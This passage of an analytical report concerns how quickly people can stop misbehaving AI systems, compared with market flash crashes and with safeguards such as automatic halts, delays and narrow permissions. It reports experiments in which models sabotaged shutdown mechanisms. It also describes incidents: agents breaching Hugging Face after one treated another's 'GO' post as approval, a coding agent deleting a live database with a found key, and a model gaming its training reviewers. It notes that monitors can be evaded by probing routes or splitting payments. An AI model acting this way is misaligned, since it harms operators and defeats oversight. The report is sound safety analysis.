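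Perez classed only two of the 1,213 incidents as involving a system that resisted a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up an unrelated political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a machine protecting itself to reach a goal.

### Why a system might resist being stopped

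A system does not need to fear death to have a reason to avoid being switched off. It only needs a goal that it cannot achieve once somebody has stopped it. Let *V* be the value it places on finishing its task, *q* the chance that people will otherwise stop it, and *c* the cost to it of preventing them. On a simple calculation, resisting is worthwhile when

*qV* > *c*

If finishing its task is worth 100 units to the system and it has a 20% chance of being stopped, the system would give up as much as 20 units to prevent the stop.

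Rewarding the system for being stopped works only if the reward is worth exactly as much to it as finishing the task, in every situation it might face. If the reward is worth less, the system still has some reason to resist, and if it is worth more, the system has a reason to get itself stopped, perhaps by misbehaving.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied this difficulty in *The Shutdown Problem* (2025). According to Perez's summary, Thornley proved three theorems showing that agents that meet fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, make this worse. A patient agent gives more weight to what it could achieve in the distant future, so it has more to lose from a stop today.

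Thornley's theorems apply to any agent that meets their conditions, but they do not show that present AI systems meet them, or that an agent that resists shutdown will succeed. Thornley leaves open whether interfering with the button might always require a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept. In the simple formula, good security raises *c*, so it can remove the system's reason to resist without changing its goal.

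In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had examined a different problem, what a system learns from repeated interruptions. Suppose a robot earns ten points for bringing in a box from outside and six for sorting one indoors. Staff interrupt half of its outdoor trips to keep it out of the rain, and it earns nothing for those trips. It then averages five points outside, so it learns to stay indoors. The staff have unintentionally taught it to avoid the place where people stop it.

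Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning, for example, judges an action by the best thing the robot could do next, rather than by what somebody made it do, so the robot still values an outdoor trip at ten points. They called such a learner "safely interruptible" because interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns to do. The result does not show that a system will leave its off switch alone if it already understands the switch and can plan ahead. Developers also train today's language-model agents differently, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to them.

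Another approach, which Perez attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to keep the system uncertain about what people want. Suppose it estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of doing them 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing them 10 units of harm. Going ahead is worth 2 units on average. If a well-informed person can stop the bad plans, the average rises to 6, so the system benefits from leaving the off switch alone. This works only while the system remains uncertain and trusts the person's judgement. If it becomes sure that its plan is good, it gains nothing from letting somebody stop it.

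Designers could instead penalize the system for disobeying a stop. But if the penalty is 1,000 units and the expected reward for finishing is 2,000, the system still gains by disobeying. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, whose work Perez also describes, prove that no finite penalty is large enough in general, so obeying a stop has to rank above every other aim. They note that even then, the system's surroundings must be able to cope with the halt.

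Rates of shutdown resistance vary widely between experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, and according to Perez, some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which ranks above a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. In a separate set of more realistic and harmless scenarios, resistance to shutdown appeared in only about 16% of cases and was among the least common kinds of misalignment. Although these rates don't measure how often agents resist in ordinary use, they show that a written instruction is a poor safeguard and that a stop should work whether or not the model cooperates.

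### What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only those of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam provide a way to stop a running system.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the courts. The company that supplies such a system must let a human overseer interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, and no public authority may order the overseer to press the button. A separate article requires a company using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but that company may lack the information to judge this.

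The duty has also yet to take effect. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and that an AI agent does not necessarily count as high-risk.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. The draft text (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is dated 13 July, so work on the bill began before the disclosure. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

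The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. These include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Another is loss of control, which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would remain in force in the meantime.

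Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that Lieu's bill was still in committee in late November, though he wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It would cover an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

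The bill's timing is poorly suited to fast incidents. Companies would have up to 15 days to report one, about six times as long as the whole Hugging Face intrusion lasted, and the department could act only after an incident had occurred. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it probably would not have applied to the intrusion, which began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. The bill's main benefit might come from requiring companies to build and maintain the controls, which they could then use without waiting for the government.

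### How quickly Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 suggests that a willing developer can take a widely used model offline within hours. The US government issued its order on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's public release. An Axios headline that Perez cites gave Anthropic's deadline for taking the model down as 90 minutes, though the actual time taken may have been different.

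This was a fairly easy test because Anthropic controlled access to the model and chose to comply, and the model was not trying to stay active. Cutting off the model would not have cancelled payments its agents had already scheduled or revoked passwords they had stored elsewhere.

The stop was much broader than the government's order required, because Anthropic could not cut off foreign nationals alone. A developer that can only stop everything at once has a reason to hesitate, because a false alarm would be so disruptive. Better controls over individual accounts or uses could therefore speed up the decision to stop and limit the disruption.

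Bringing the models back took 19 days, and access returned in stages. Perez compares this with the US Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The agency let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing, then kept the fleet on the ground until each aircraft had received specified corrections. None of the AI laws Perez examined specifies who may restart a halted system or what evidence they need. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after repairing the software it knew the agents had compromised, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

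## When the AI acts faster than any overseer can respond

A developer can shorten the response delay by hiring more staff, training them better and giving them clearer authority, but people will still need some time to see a signal, understand it and act. If an AI system completes the harm before then, no human response can prevent it.

### The shortest possible response

A person who only has to press a button when a light comes on takes about a fifth of a second to react. Practice brings people close to this figure, but nobody gets far below it, because the eyes, nerves and muscles need that long. Real tasks take longer. In the driving studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the fastest group average was 0.69 seconds, even though drivers can see the road and don't have to read anything.

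An overseer of an AI agent usually has to read something before responding, and at about four words a second, a 40-word alert takes ten seconds. The overseer could press the stop button without reading the alert, but a machine can react to an alarm sooner than a person can. If the person is there to judge the situation, the practical minimum is closer to ten seconds than to the fifth of a second a simple reaction takes, assuming they are already looking at the screen.

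Hiring more people doesn't lower this minimum. Ten people watching the same screen are less likely than one to miss the alert, but each still needs ten seconds to read it.

### Four ways to outrun a person

An AI system can do harm with a single instantaneous act, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. A person can help only by intervening while the system is still preparing, which may take hours, or by undoing the damage afterwards.

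A system can also finish a burst of actions before anyone can react. A faulty payment agent that makes 50 transfers a second will make a hundred in two seconds. Stopping it after the first transfer would save nearly all the money, but nobody can intervene within the fiftieth of a second before the next one.

Stock markets have bursts like this. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* describes "mini flash crashes", in which one share's price moves at least 0.8% in one direction in less than 1.5 seconds. Researchers counted 18,520 of them between 2006 and 2011, and about a dozen still happen on the US market each day. They are usually too brief for people to observe as they happen.

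**Many copies working in parallel** can act faster than an overseer can respond, even if each copy is slow. If one agent takes 1,000 minutes on average to find a security hole by random trial and error, a thousand agents searching independently will find the first hole in about one minute on average. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, reports that the agents in OpenAI's July incident developed a universal cheat for their test within four hours. In four hours, a thousand agents would put in 4,000 hours of work, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Extra copies help much less when each step depends on the result of the one before.

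Finally, **automated systems can react to each other**. If two shops use pricing programs that each undercut the other by 1%, and the programs make 100 changes a second between them, the price falls by 63% in one second, even though both programs are following their owners' instructions.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a single order or a chain reaction between trading programs caused a mini flash crash. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of cases, though many people had blamed programs reacting to one another. The difference matters for prevention because someone can check a large order before sending it, whereas a chain reaction may involve no order that looks dangerous by itself.

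### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database. The next day, its founder, Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of a system used for testing. It had a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without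 asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane, and also removed the backups, because they were in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's own account of its reasons is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, part of the failure was an honest mistake. It was also reckless to use a key it had come across to delete something it hadn't checked.

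The agent took nine seconds, less time than it takes to read a 40-word alert, but even a slower agent would have been hard to stop. Railway's system began such deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them, so halting the agent just after it sent the command would probably have saved nothing. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but doing so within five would not have saved the data either.

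The speed of the recovery mattered much more. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and says that Railway took two days to recover the data. But in Crane's post, he had been waiting 30 hours to hear whether recovery was possible. By then the firms were already working again, with large gaps in their records. If Railway had recovered the data twice as fast, they would have been spared about a day of this disruption.

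Railway eventually restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate off-site disaster backups, and that the agent's command had made the customer's backups look unavailable. People could therefore undo the deletion days later, but not the disruption on Saturday.

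Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours before making them final, and the company has since extended this delay to the route the agent used. If the delay had applied there at the time, Crane's ten-minute response would have left more than 47 hours to stop the deletion, even with the agent acting just as quickly.

### Knight Capital

The other two cases come from the stock market, and neither involved misaligned AI. The trading programs followed fixed rules, so these cases are evidence only about what happens when machines act much faster than their human supervisors.

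Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, faulty software lost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, describes the morning in detail in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had been updating a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. On that server, a setting meant to switch on the new code switched on an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders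 had been filled. Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

That is about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have reviewed them one at a time. But the loss built up over 45 minutes, which is long enough for people to respond. If it grew steadily, it grew by about $10 million a minute:

| Time until the orders stopped | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
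| 45 minutes | $460 million |
| 22½ minutes | $230 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 10 seconds | $1.7 million |
| A fifth of a second | $34,000 |

A response twice as fast would therefore have saved roughly $230 million. It might have saved more, because the staff accidentally made the fault worse while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old function there too. If they did this late in the episode, the losses were greatest in the last minutes.

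Knight's staff seem to have taken much longer to decide what to do than to notice that something was wrong. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so the staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading.

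Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the system, without knowing the cause. Even if that had cost $10 million in lost business, ending the trading about a minute sooner would have saved as much.

However, no person could have kept the account within its $2 million limit. Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

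The best opportunity to intervene came before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails containing an error message that named the old function. If someone had understood the first e-mail and taken 45 minutes to fix the problem, they would have finished 44 minutes before trading began at 9:30, and Knight would have avoided the loss. But the company had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

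### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the official documents, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

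At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures based on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very fast, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep what it was selling. If every contract it sold led to 20 contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would then sell 9% of 20, or 1.8 contracts, for each one it had sold the minute before. After five minutes, it would be selling about 19 times as fast.

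| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program began selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini fell by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It fell another 1.7%, while high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200 more |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic pause stopped trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000 |
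| About 3:00 | Most share prices were back to normal |

Someone who reacted in 15 seconds instead of 30 would still have missed the steepest part of the fall.

The company selling the contracts had longer to respond. If its staff had needed 15 minutes to see the danger and cancel the sale, they would have acted at 2:47, after the E-Mini reached its lowest point. Cancelling it in half that time would have stopped the sale before 2:40, when the sharp fall had not yet begun. Even that might not have prevented the crash, because the program accounted for less than half of the net selling by long-term investors up to 2:45. US authorities later also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-Mini market that day.

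How quickly people responded mattered more for individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices fell too far, and staff had to decide whether to resume. They wondered whether the prices were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and even whether a catastrophe had happened without their knowing. While they checked, many firms reduced their trading or withdrew, leaving almost nobody to buy certain shares. Quicker checks might have shortened the disruption, but firms that resumed without checking might have traded on false prices.

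People undid some of the damage. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. They did not cancel trades below that threshold, such as a sale at half the 2:40 price.

### Will AI make every human response too slow?

Wiener's argument about the speed of machines can be extended, beyond what he concluded, to say that people will eventually be too slow to prevent any serious harm by AI. The main reply is that large-scale harm usually takes more than fast thinking. Factories take months to build, chemicals take time to react, and people in an institution take time to carry out new orders, however quickly an AI plans.

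A simple formula shows where the two sides differ. Let *a* be the time the AI's own work would take at today's speed, *s* the number of times faster it becomes, and *w* the time it spends waiting for physical processes or other people:

time to complete the harm = *a*/*s* + *w*

Suppose a harmful plan needs 60 days of an AI's work and 30 days of waiting. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the plan takes 36 days instead of 90. If it becomes a hundred times as fast, the plan still takes more than 30 days. But if the harm is purely digital and requires almost no waiting, the same hundredfold speed-up cuts the plan from 60 days to about 14 hours. People who disagree about whether AI will outrun its overseers may therefore be thinking of different kinds of harm.

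The best-documented AI incident of 2026 seems at first to support the reply. OpenAI dates the first attempt to compromise its software store to 8 May, when an agent couldn't open the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task. The attempt came 64 days before the agents breached Hugging Face and 74 days before OpenAI announced its role.

The agents became much quicker as the incident went on. After the first attempt, they took 18 days to reach the internet through the software store. When the cybersecurity tests resumed in July, they found a new route within about a day. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the July agents had a different task and had been trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Still, it is a reason not to assume the next incident will take weeks.

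From that point, the agents took about 76 hours to breach Hugging Face. Agents ten times as fast would take nearly eight hours. OpenAI aims to pause such activity within an hour of a monitor flagging it, which would leave plenty of time if the monitor flagged the internet access promptly. Agents a hundred times as fast would take about 46 minutes, so a pause after an hour would be too late.

Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the incident's immediate consequences were limited, but might not have been if the agents had behaved similarly inside a hospital or power grid. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. A slow incident that leaves thousands of messages is easier to document than a quick or well-hidden one, so the best-documented case may not be typical.

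People can also lose the chance to prevent harm long before the harm is complete, as when a model copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control. By contrast, the deletion at PocketOS took seconds, but Railway could still reverse it days later.

People are already too slow to stop some individual acts by an AI. They will be too slow to stop more kinds of harm if companies let AI systems make irreversible payments, set drug doses or switch off power without a delay, and if the preparation looks like ordinary work. The same is true if companies automate the laboratories, factories and approval processes that an AI would otherwise have to wait for. How often an AI acts before its overseers can respond therefore depends on what people connect it to as well as how fast it can think.

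The reply holds when the harm requires at least one slow step that people can recognise and still reverse.

Overseers also have to check often enough. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine for a month and lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Somebody checking the accounts each week could have caught this early. The paper argues that regulators' current intermittent monitoring does not equip them to oversee agents effectively or intervene when necessary. An inspector who visited OpenAI on one random day in 2026 would have had only about a 20% chance of arriving during the 74-day incident. An inspector who came every week would have visited at least ten times during it, but would still have had to recognise what they were seeing.

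## Safeguards that do not wait for a person

A 48-hour hold on deletions would have protected PocketOS's database better than its founder could have by reacting faster. A company whose overseers cannot act fast enough can often make other changes, such as giving them more time or limiting how much a single action can destroy.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Does someone have to recognise the harm? |
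|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Shortens the response delay | No, but the conduct has to cross a set limit or trigger a detector |
| Approval or a waiting period before an irreversible act | Lengthens the time to harm | Yes, before the act |
| Narrow permissions | Lower ρ, the most that one decision can cost | No |
| Backups and undo | Turn permanent harm into temporary harm | Yes, before the backups expire |
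| Slower operation or development | Gives people more time at every stage | Yes |

### Automatic stops

An automatic stop triggers when something crosses a limit that people set beforehand. Suppose an agent starts deleting 50 backups at one a minute, and the storage system blocks more than five deletions an hour without a person's approval. The sixth attempt fails, leaving 45 backups intact even if everyone is asleep. Somebody still has to work out what happened, but the harm doesn't grow in the meantime.

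After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it needed safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". The same month, Anthropic described a working example, an AI classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

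Ending the task is an important part of this safeguard. Anthropic explains that the automatic check in Claude Code blocks a risky action but lets the agent look for another route. That is convenient for a programmer whose agent has made one careless choice, but it gives a persistent agent more attempts. If the check has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, an agent that tries ten routes has about a 65% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.9^10).

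Developers can also give an agent a reason to stop by itself. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the intrusion. OpenAI now trains models to report a broken or impossible task, ask for clarification or stop safely. Raftari likewise argues that an agent facing an impossible task needs an authorised way to finish without solving it. This should reduce how often other safeguards have to act, but it relies on the model's cooperation, so it can't replace them.

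### How stock markets redesigned their halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic stops for decades, and they had to redesign them after the crash of May 2010. The market-wide halt at the time required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow was down about 9% at its worst, so the halt never took effect.

Regulators first added a five-minute pause in trading a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes. But the pause came only after a trade at a bad price, and a single mistaken trade could trigger it. From 2013, exchanges replaced it with Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

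They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19. A working group of exchanges and financial firms reported the following year that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The index closed about 12% down on one of the four days, but it never reached the 13% threshold. Nobody can know what the index would have done without the halts, and the exchanges were partly judging their own rules.

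Some economists think the prospect of a trading halt can help cause the price fall that triggers it, which is known as the magnet effect. Investors who expect trading to stop may rush to sell while they still can, pushing the price towards the threshold. In a mathematical model of a market with a halt, Hui Chen and colleagues found that prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

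The working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. This is weak evidence against the effect, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, leaving investors little time to react to an approaching threshold.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, it introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached the second threshold within about two minutes of reopening from the first halt, and the regulator suspended the rules after four trading days. The two thresholds were so close together that investors had good reason to sell quickly after the first halt. But bad news was also pushing prices down, so the halts were probably not the only cause of the fall.

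An AI agent that knows where a limit lies can work around it. If payments over $10,000 need approval, it can make eleven payments of $9,500. A limit on the total and random checks below the threshold make this harder. Training creates a similar problem, because a model that repeatedly encounters a monitor may learn to evade it. Anthropic changed its classifier before using it in training, to avoid rewarding evasion.

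### Stops that fire wrongly

Automatic stops also interrupt harmless activity. On 24 August 2015, Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 shares and funds. Many were funds that hold a collection of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they couldn't do so reliably while trading kept stopping. Some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Although each pause followed the rules, together they made the disorder harder to correct.

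The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 had a milder version of this problem. When they detected a potentially dangerous biology question, they switched to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that reduced these switches by about 85%. If the update lets through no additional dangerous questions, at least that share of the earlier switches was unnecessary. These safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model, but a detector for misaligned agents faces the same trade-off.

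The automatic check in Claude Code has two stages, a fast filter and then a closer look at whatever the filter flags. In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions, the fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task, adding the closer look raised the share that got through from about 7% to 17%.

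If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the closer look avoids about 810 false alarms for each dangerous action, but makes the check about ten percentage points more likely to miss that action. On average, this is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action is less than about 7,800 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may well be true for ordinary programming. For an agent that controls a hospital's drug pumps, the stricter filter would probably be better, provided that blocking a dose is safe.

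False alarms do less damage if people can resume a paused agent without losing its work, but people may still become too quick to dismiss alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Approval and delay before an irreversible act

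Requiring approval in advance removes the need for a fast response, but it works best when an agent has to request it only for the few actions that nobody could undo.

The approval also has to come from someone entitled to give it. During the July intrusion, one of OpenAI's agents held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because the code would harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A written rule to wait for approval would not have helped, because the agent did wait. The system that carries out the action has to check for approval itself, through a channel that agents cannot write to.

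A waiting period gives people time to cancel an act without requiring anyone to approve it. It must last longer than they take to notice the problem. An e-mail program that holds each message for 30 seconds protects a sender who quickly spots a typo, but not a company that discovers a month later that its agent has been leaking documents. OpenAI's decisive alert came 199 hours after the first breach of Hugging Face, and a 48-hour hold would have expired by then.

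Delays also make agents less useful by slowing them down. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each of the eight irreversible ones is delayed by half an hour, the delays add up to four hours. The agent loses much less time if it can do other work while it waits, and more if every later step depends on the delayed action. For a stock trader or an emergency dispatcher, even a minute may be too long.

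For most office work, though, waiting is the better choice. A firm that holds payments to new suppliers until the next morning loses very little and has a night to notice fraud. Where a delay would itself do serious harm, the firm has to rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

### Capping the loss from one decision

Narrow permissions limit damage even when nobody is watching. If a travel-booking agent has a card with a $500 limit, one bad decision can cost at most $500, whether the cause is a mistake, an attack or misalignment. The firm also needs to cap total spending across all copies of the agent, because 200 copies could otherwise spend $100,000.

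In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that software outside the model should enforce such limits. A model instructed not to spend more than $500 can still try to, but a limit set at the bank blocks the payment whatever the model decides. They think a provider's first task is to list everything an agent can do to the outside world, along with its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such a list might have warned PocketOS about the access key its agent found.

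Agents can combine their permissions, so listing them one at a time is not enough. Suppose one agent can read customers' records and another can send e-mail, but neither can do both. If they share a folder, the first can save the records there and the second can e-mail them. Raftari therefore recommends testing what an agent could reach by combining its tools, instead of checking each tool separately.

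An agent may also gain access that nobody gave it. In Google's tests, Gemini entered one organisation's systems by guessing a password and two others' with credentials it found in public. Raftari concludes that the testing system should check that a target is within the agreed scope before the agent logs in.

Both developers narrowed their agents' access in 2026. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections by default and gave fewer people and programs standing access to sensitive systems. It did much of this before the July disclosures, but it acknowledges that its cybersecurity tests had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI is adding isolation so that breaking into one service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

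Anyone who restricts an agent this way also has to maintain the restrictions. Anthropic calls isolation safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure it for each new capability. A company in a hurry may find it easier to give an agent broad access, and may not see the drawbacks until something goes wrong.

### Making harm reversible

Backups let staff recover from damage even when they respond slowly. If an agent corrupts a database on Monday and staff restore Sunday's copy on Thursday, they lose four days of work instead of the whole database. The agent must not be able to alter the backups, and at least one must be older than the damage. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent begins falsifying records 85 days before anyone notices, every remaining copy contains false records.

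Developers can also undo training. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even when the task didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. It also changed the training tasks, since the model might otherwise have learned the same habits again.

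Some harms cannot be undone, such as the leak of a confidential file or a fatal dose of a drug. The ability to undo actions is most valuable for data and software, where most agents currently work.

### Watchers with the same faults, and harm that looks ordinary

Many automatic stops rely on one AI to judge another. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers are Claude models instructed or specially trained to detect violations of its rules. A flaw shared by Claude models could therefore affect both a Claude agent and the classifier monitoring it. Similarly, in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models wrongly excused another Claude model's refusals.

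A monitor from a different developer may catch more, and so may one that cannot see the agent's explanations. The check in Claude Code does not read them, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve a command. That would help against the failure in which Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing real was at stake. But a monitor that ignores an agent's reasoning may miss an openly stated bad intention, so there is a case for also using one that reads it. Simple rules, such as a spending limit, avoid the risk that a monitor will share the agent's mistaken judgments.

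Harmful acts that look like ordinary work are harder to stop. For example, an agent that pays invoices could invent a supplier and send it $200 a month. The payments would trigger no alarm, a manager would probably approve them, and a waiting period would pass without an objection. Some people conclude that none of these safeguards helps against a subtle enough system.

A limit on an AI agent's permissions works even if nobody recognises that the agent is committing fraud. If the agent can pay unverified suppliers at most $1,000 a month in total, it can't steal more than $12,000 a year from the firm that way, however convincing its invoices are. But it is difficult to set a similar limit on the harm from bad advice or subtly flawed research. One false conclusion might mislead a whole company, and people can't undo decisions based on it until they discover the error.

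### Slowing an agent, and slowing development

People can also limit how fast an agent acts. If overseers need 15 minutes to respond, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a minute can take 15,000 before they stop it, but one limited to ten a minute can take only 150. The limit slows every task, including harmless ones, so it makes most sense where a mistake would be unusually serious.

Another way to give people more time is to slow development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. OpenAI had already paused some training after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

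*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. This is like a hold on deletions, except that it delays the use of one AI to help build the next.

A wait limits how fast such a chain can run. If every model must wait 60 days before helping to build its successor, the chain can advance at most six times a year, however fast the models work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would allow at most 26 advances a year. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time. The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next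 model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

Several critics think the proposal is too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain a year or two.

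The delay is short because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research one and a half times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does the research it would have done in 40 days with the new model, so it loses only 20 days.

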